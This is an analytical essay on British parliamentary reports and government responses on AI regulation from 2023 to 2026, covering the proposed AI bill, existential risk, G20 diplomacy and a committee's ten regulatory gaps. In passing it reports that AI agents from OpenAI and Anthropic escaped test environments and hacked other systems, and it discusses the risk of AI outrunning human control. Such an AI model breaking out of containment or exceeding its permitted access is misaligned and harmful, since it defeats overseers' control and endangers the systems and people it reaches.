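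The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the safe development of advanced AI. At a second summit, in Seoul the following May, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU signed a separate declaration on making their rules work together. That group, which did not include China, is perhaps the nearest thing to the committee's forum, though its declaration was about safety and innovation, not mutual defence.

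In 2023 the committee said that developing common rules "must be an international undertaking". In its final report it praised the Bletchley summit but was "unconvinced" that a global regime was realistic or desirable, and wanted summits to concentrate on dialogue about safety and on sharing good practice. It pointed to the rivalry between America and China. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its links with American partners, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it.

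This is decent evidence that a global regime is unrealistic, but it does not show that one is undesirable. For that second claim, the committee offered little beyond the thought that different rules might reflect healthy economic competition. That may be true of rules on recruitment software, but it is less persuasive for a danger that crosses borders.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, is now attempting something more ambitious. In September 2026 he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes America, China and Russia, to seek a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

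- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

No country is likely to object to these aims in principle. Independent checking will be the hardest to agree on, because experts would need access to unreleased models. Even the AI Security Institute gets that access only with the developers' cooperation. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

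Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His government still puts international agreement ahead of a dedicated British law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported.

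### Existential risk

The twelfth challenge is oddly worded because it begins with people who think AI is "a major threat to human life" but concludes that governance must protect national security. The focus on national security fits the warnings that Jess Whittlestone, of the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, gave the committee about new biological and chemical weapons, accidental escalation between states and weaker nuclear deterrence. It fits poorly with the fear that nobody will be able to control an AI system, since an uncontrollable one would endanger every country at once.

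The committee took much of its case for existential risk from the press. Two months before the government put him in charge of its AI taskforce, the investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that "God-like AI" might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, said in June 2023 that the models expected in two years could be dangerous enough to "kill many humans, not all humans".

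Osborne and his fellow researcher Michael Cohen made the case to the MPs in person. Osborne thought predictions of catastrophe could come true, and that international agreements on nuclear weapons offered a model for preventing one. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed. If every country understood this, he said, none would race to reach it.

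Cohen's conclusion holds only if countries agree that disaster is close to certain, or can check that the others have stopped. Suppose a government thinks the button has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of giving dominance to whoever presses it, and expects a rival to press it anyway. Holding back would leave the danger in place and let the rival gain dominance, so the government has a reason to press it first. AI also differs from the button in that each step towards it is profitable.

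The sceptics the committee quoted did not really dispute the danger. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, complained that focusing on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, left no room to discuss anything else, which could be true even if the danger is real. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review suggested that "if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is". That rule would have led readers to dismiss the atomic bomb, which H. G. Wells described in a 1914 novel, three decades before one was built.

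In 2024 the committee said that regulators should concentrate on present harms and leave existential risk mainly to the national security services, with help from the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It said the government's description of the risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared to be accurate. But it had just quoted an expert paper that found no consensus on how likely such risks were, so its basis for accepting "low" is unclear.

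The two-year period in Clifford's forecast ended in June 2025 without a catastrophe, but he had forecast what models would be able to do, not how many people would die. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This only partly supports his forecast, because Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help.

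Paragraph 16 of the interim report has held up less well. In it, the committee likened AI to other tools and warned against seeing it as sentient, self-improving or independent. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. People had set the agents their tasks, but it would be a stretch to say that users had instructed them to break in.

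Self-improvement has been partly achieved. AI agents now write code and run experiments for the companies developing the next models, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*. People still set the priorities and judge the results. The break-ins are not evidence for or against AI sentience.

Paragraph 16 was a fair description of ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, but it was poor guidance for policy, especially as the MPs had said in the previous paragraph that the speed of progress had surprised even well-informed observers. The comparison with a tool still fits many cases, perhaps including the attack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in November 2026. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack.

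In 2024 the committee advised governments to discuss existential risk at international meetings if it came to seem more acute. Burnham's plan for the G20 roughly follows that advice. He announced the plan in September 2026, but he set out its four aims on 30 November, the day after the AI Security Institute (2026) issued a letter on the risk. In it, the institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

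By then, MPs had heard from former AI company employees, a kind of witness missing in 2023. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns, and the MPs put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted at the same hearing that the government had not decided how or when to act.

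## The call for an AI bill and the governments' answers

The committee left most of its answers for the final report, but in paragraphs 102 to 108 of the interim report it asked ministers to include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would list the government's planned bills for the coming session of Parliament. More than three years later, no British government has introduced such a bill.

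### The argument for a short bill

The committee's argument for a bill was mainly about timing. Ministers expected to introduce a due regard duty eventually, which would need an Act of Parliament. An election was due by January 2025, so the session opening in November 2023 was the last chance to pass one before it. The committee thought that if ministers missed that chance, a new law was unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then other countries' rules, above all the EU's AI Act, might have become the standard in practice and "be hard to displace".

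The committee named only one measure for the bill, the due regard duty, although it left room for others. The duty would not have given a regulator such as Ofcom, which oversees broadcasting and online safety, any new powers, or placed any obligation on an AI company. The rules for businesses that use AI, such as a bank with a biased lending program, would also have stayed the same.

The bill was therefore a poor defence against the danger the committee described. The EU's Act binds companies that sell AI in Europe, so they have a reason to build their products around it. A British law telling British regulators to consider five principles would give foreign developers no such reason. The committee's stronger argument was that ministers already expected to want this duty, though they had said they would first see how regulators managed without it.

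In paragraph 107, the committee asked the government to confirm whether it would legislate "in the next Parliament", which means after the election. It presumably meant the next session, since it had just argued against waiting until after the election.

Two other requests may have mattered more than the bill. The committee asked for a regulatory gap analysis, a review of whether regulators had the staff, money and legal powers to apply the principles. The government had admitted in its white paper that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", and had promised to assess the main ones within six months. The committee added the question of powers. A regulator can do little with a duty to consider fairness if it cannot demand to see how a program works.

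The committee also thought the twelve challenges might need stronger central coordination. Katherine Holden of techUK had suggested enlarging the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance already work together. The committee praised the forum but did not say how central coordination should be strengthened.

Although the committee wanted ministers to act quickly, it did not ask developers to slow down. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The committee was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". It gave no reasons, and did not say whether a pause would be a good idea if governments could enforce one.

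### The Conservative government's reply

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had hinted at his answer before the committee agreed its report. On 4 July 2023 he told the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". He said it could start by getting access to the models and testing them.

The King's Speech on 7 November did not include an AI bill. Nine days later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply. Ministers accepted the twelve challenges and said they would not rush to legislate. On international cooperation, they could point to the Bletchley summit two weeks earlier. The committee had also asked who would sit on the Foundation Model Taskforce, what its terms of reference were and which public services would test AI first. By the time of the reply, the taskforce had become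 the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched around the time of the summit. Ministers later confirmed they would carry out the gap analysis, but had not published it when the committee finished its work in May 2024.

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, defended this approach before the committee on 13 December. She did not rule out a law, but thought the government should understand the risks before writing one. In February 2024 ministers said they would legislate only if they found that existing law and voluntary commitments were not dealing with the risks, and that binding rules would do so without unduly holding back innovation and competition. These conditions are reasonable, but they had no measurements or deadlines, so only ministers could say when they had been met.

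The committee's evidence partly supports the government's caution. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Holden told the MPs that it relied on "a static list of high-risk applications" and was "not particularly future-proofed", while Hugh Milward of Microsoft called the European approach "a model of how not to do it". Both spoke for companies that the Act would regulate, but Holden had a point, because European legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the legislative process. In June 2023, executives from 150 businesses protested that the new rules would burden developers regardless of how people used their models.

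A detailed British law from 2021 would probably have needed the same revisions. That is an argument against detailed laws, but it doesn't apply to the bill the committee proposed, which was too vague to go out of date.

### A softer line in the final report

The committee published its final report in the last week of the Parliament and said its conclusions applied to whoever won the election, according to its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It no longer asked for an immediate bill. Greg Clark said the next government should instead "stand ready to legislate quickly" if any regulator turned out to lack the powers it needed, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

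This was a retreat, since in 2023 the committee had thought the due regard duty alone was reason enough for a bill. It was also a better proposal, because it called for published criteria that anyone could check. The committee wanted the government to say what would trigger legislation, such as how well models performed or how much compute their training used, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether models had met those criteria. If one criterion had been an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, ministers would have had to explain themselves in the summer of 2026.

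The committee also thought regulators had too little money. In February 2024 the government had offered them £10 million to prepare for AI. Shared equally among 14 regulators, that is about £714,000 each, or 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. That percentage implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion, of which the full £10 million is about 0.12%.

Wages are a more useful comparison than turnover, because a regulator does not need to be as rich as the companies it regulates. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year to employ, £714,000 pays for seven for a year. That might be enough for a small regulator but not for Ofcom, which was also taking on duties under the new Online Safety Act. The committee asked for more money and suggested that an industry levy could provide some of it.

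The committee also worried about whether the AI Safety Institute could access models before their public release. Computer Weekly noted its concern about reports in Politico that some developers had not given the institute access for testing. Clark said developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models, and he wanted the next government to name any developer that refused. Naming might embarrass a company that cared about its reputation, but the agreement was voluntary, so ministers could do nothing more if a company still refused.

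### Labour's promise

Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month mentioned such rules but did not name a bill. Parliament published the new government's reply to the final report on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report came out.

This reply went further than the Conservatives'. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, ministers agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI. They would consult "shortly" on rules for the developers of the most powerful systems and would give the institute a basis in law. Existing regulators would continue to oversee the use of AI in particular fields.

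Labour was promising a different bill from the one the committee had wanted in 2023, which would have bound regulators but not developers. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute warned that a narrow bill on safety would be only a first step, and said ministers should make that clear.

Ministers did not publish the consultation in 2025. In February the press reported that the government was holding back, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a delay of at least another year. In January 2026 an MP asked what safeguards the government planned for AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered that a range of existing rules already applied to it, including data protection and equality law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial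 Intelligence* (2026).

One peer told the House of Lords on 4 June that "wait and see has really led to partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer gave the example of young people whose job applications AI had rejected without their knowing it, a kind of harm the committee had described three years before in its challenge on bias.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and divided responsibility for technology among several departments (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Narayan became Minister for AI, with a right to attend Cabinet. On 4 September the committee, which had a new chair by then, wrote to congratulate him. It also asked about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits that July, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026,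 *AI safety and ARIA governance*).

Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about regulation twelve days later. In his reply, Narayan (2026) denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the previous week, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

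More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The government said a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A sizeable group in Parliament now supported stopping development, an idea the science committee had dismissed in two sentences in 2023.

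### Ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October 2026 and agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later. The science committee took nine months to produce its interim report. Byrne's committee had, however, already held hearings on AI and work that year, and it planned further reports.

In the report, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

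1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' claims about safety.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before they release it.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
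7. The government cannot restrict or stop the use of a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that developers cannot reverse.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The second gap is that the AI Security Institute still depends on developers' goodwill, a problem Clark had complained about in 2024. Byrne's committee pointed out that goodwill does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If the institute found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer thought the danger was exaggerated, the developer could release it anyway.

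The committee thought Britain might need a combination of laws aimed at known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It told the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of these and the hardest to write. A developer would need to know how much prevention is enough, but experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). A law could require companies to report incidents or protect whistleblowers without settling those disagreements. The argument for waiting is therefore much weaker against these requirements than against fixed technical standards, where it is fairly good. Incident reports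 would also help ministers gain the understanding that Donelan wanted before she legislated.

Somebody would have to enforce these laws, and the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, as Byrne's committee noted. The Tony Blair Institute thinks the AI Security Institute should not become one. Companies that now voluntarily show it unreleased models might well be more guarded with a body that could fine them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for a separate, single AI regulator.

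The proposals since 2023 have moved from the regulators to the companies:

| Proposal | Who it would bind | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Science committee, August 2023 | Existing regulators | A duty to consider the five principles |
| Labour government, January 2025 | Developers of the most powerful models | Rules to be settled after a consultation |
| Human rights committee, September 2026 | The whole AI supply chain | Duties according to risk, under a single regulator |
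| Byrne's committee, November 2026 | Mainly developers | A duty to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws |

### Principles before a bill

Byrne questioned Burnham at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, twelve days after the report came out. Burnham set out the four aims of his proposed Manchester Compact, and Byrne said they echoed much of the report, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Both the report and the compact call for developers to report incidents and for independent experts to check their work. Burnham suggested that the experts could be based inside the companies, but he did not propose any legal power to make a company let them in.

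Byrne raised this difficulty himself. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work, and asked whether the companies would really accept the principles. Burnham answered that he had spoken to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. This was not very reassuring, since a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer to withhold awkward evidence.

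When asked about an AI bill, Burnham put international principles first. Business Quarter reported that he pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, through which ministers could add some requirements, but accepted that it did not fully deal with AI. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill will tighten security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help a hospital prepare for an attack by an AI agent, but it is not designed to control how developers train such agents.

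The government's reply to the human rights committee on 20 November had already relied on existing regulators. The government has not set a timetable for an AI bill. Under the two-month convention, its reply to Byrne's committee is due in January 2027.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended waiting more bluntly, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass". Constantin (2026) reported his remarks on 7 December in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Byrne's committee had acknowledged part of the problem, which is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A developer that disliked a British rule could stop selling in Britain and lose only a modest share of its customers.

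How likely a company is to leave Britain over an AI law depends on what the law requires. A company might leave to avoid unlimited liability, but it would be unlikely to abandon a large, rich market to avoid reporting incidents. Having no AI law does not guarantee access to models either. Britain had none in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

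### Whether the EU set the standard

Single jurisdictions have passed AI laws. California passed one in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though it has an advantage because many of them are based there. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

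The committee was therefore right that others would legislate while Britain waited. It was too optimistic in guessing that a missed chance to legislate would mean no British law until late 2025. It was only partly right in warning that the EU's Act would become the standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the rules on general-purpose models, but Meta refused. The United States has not adopted a similar national law, and California's law is much narrower than the EU's.

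In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's main rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. The proposal casts doubt on the idea that the Act is becoming a global standard, and it supports Holden's complaint that the Act was too rigid. Even so, a British company that sells AI in France has to follow the Act, and Britain has no vote on its contents because it has left the EU.
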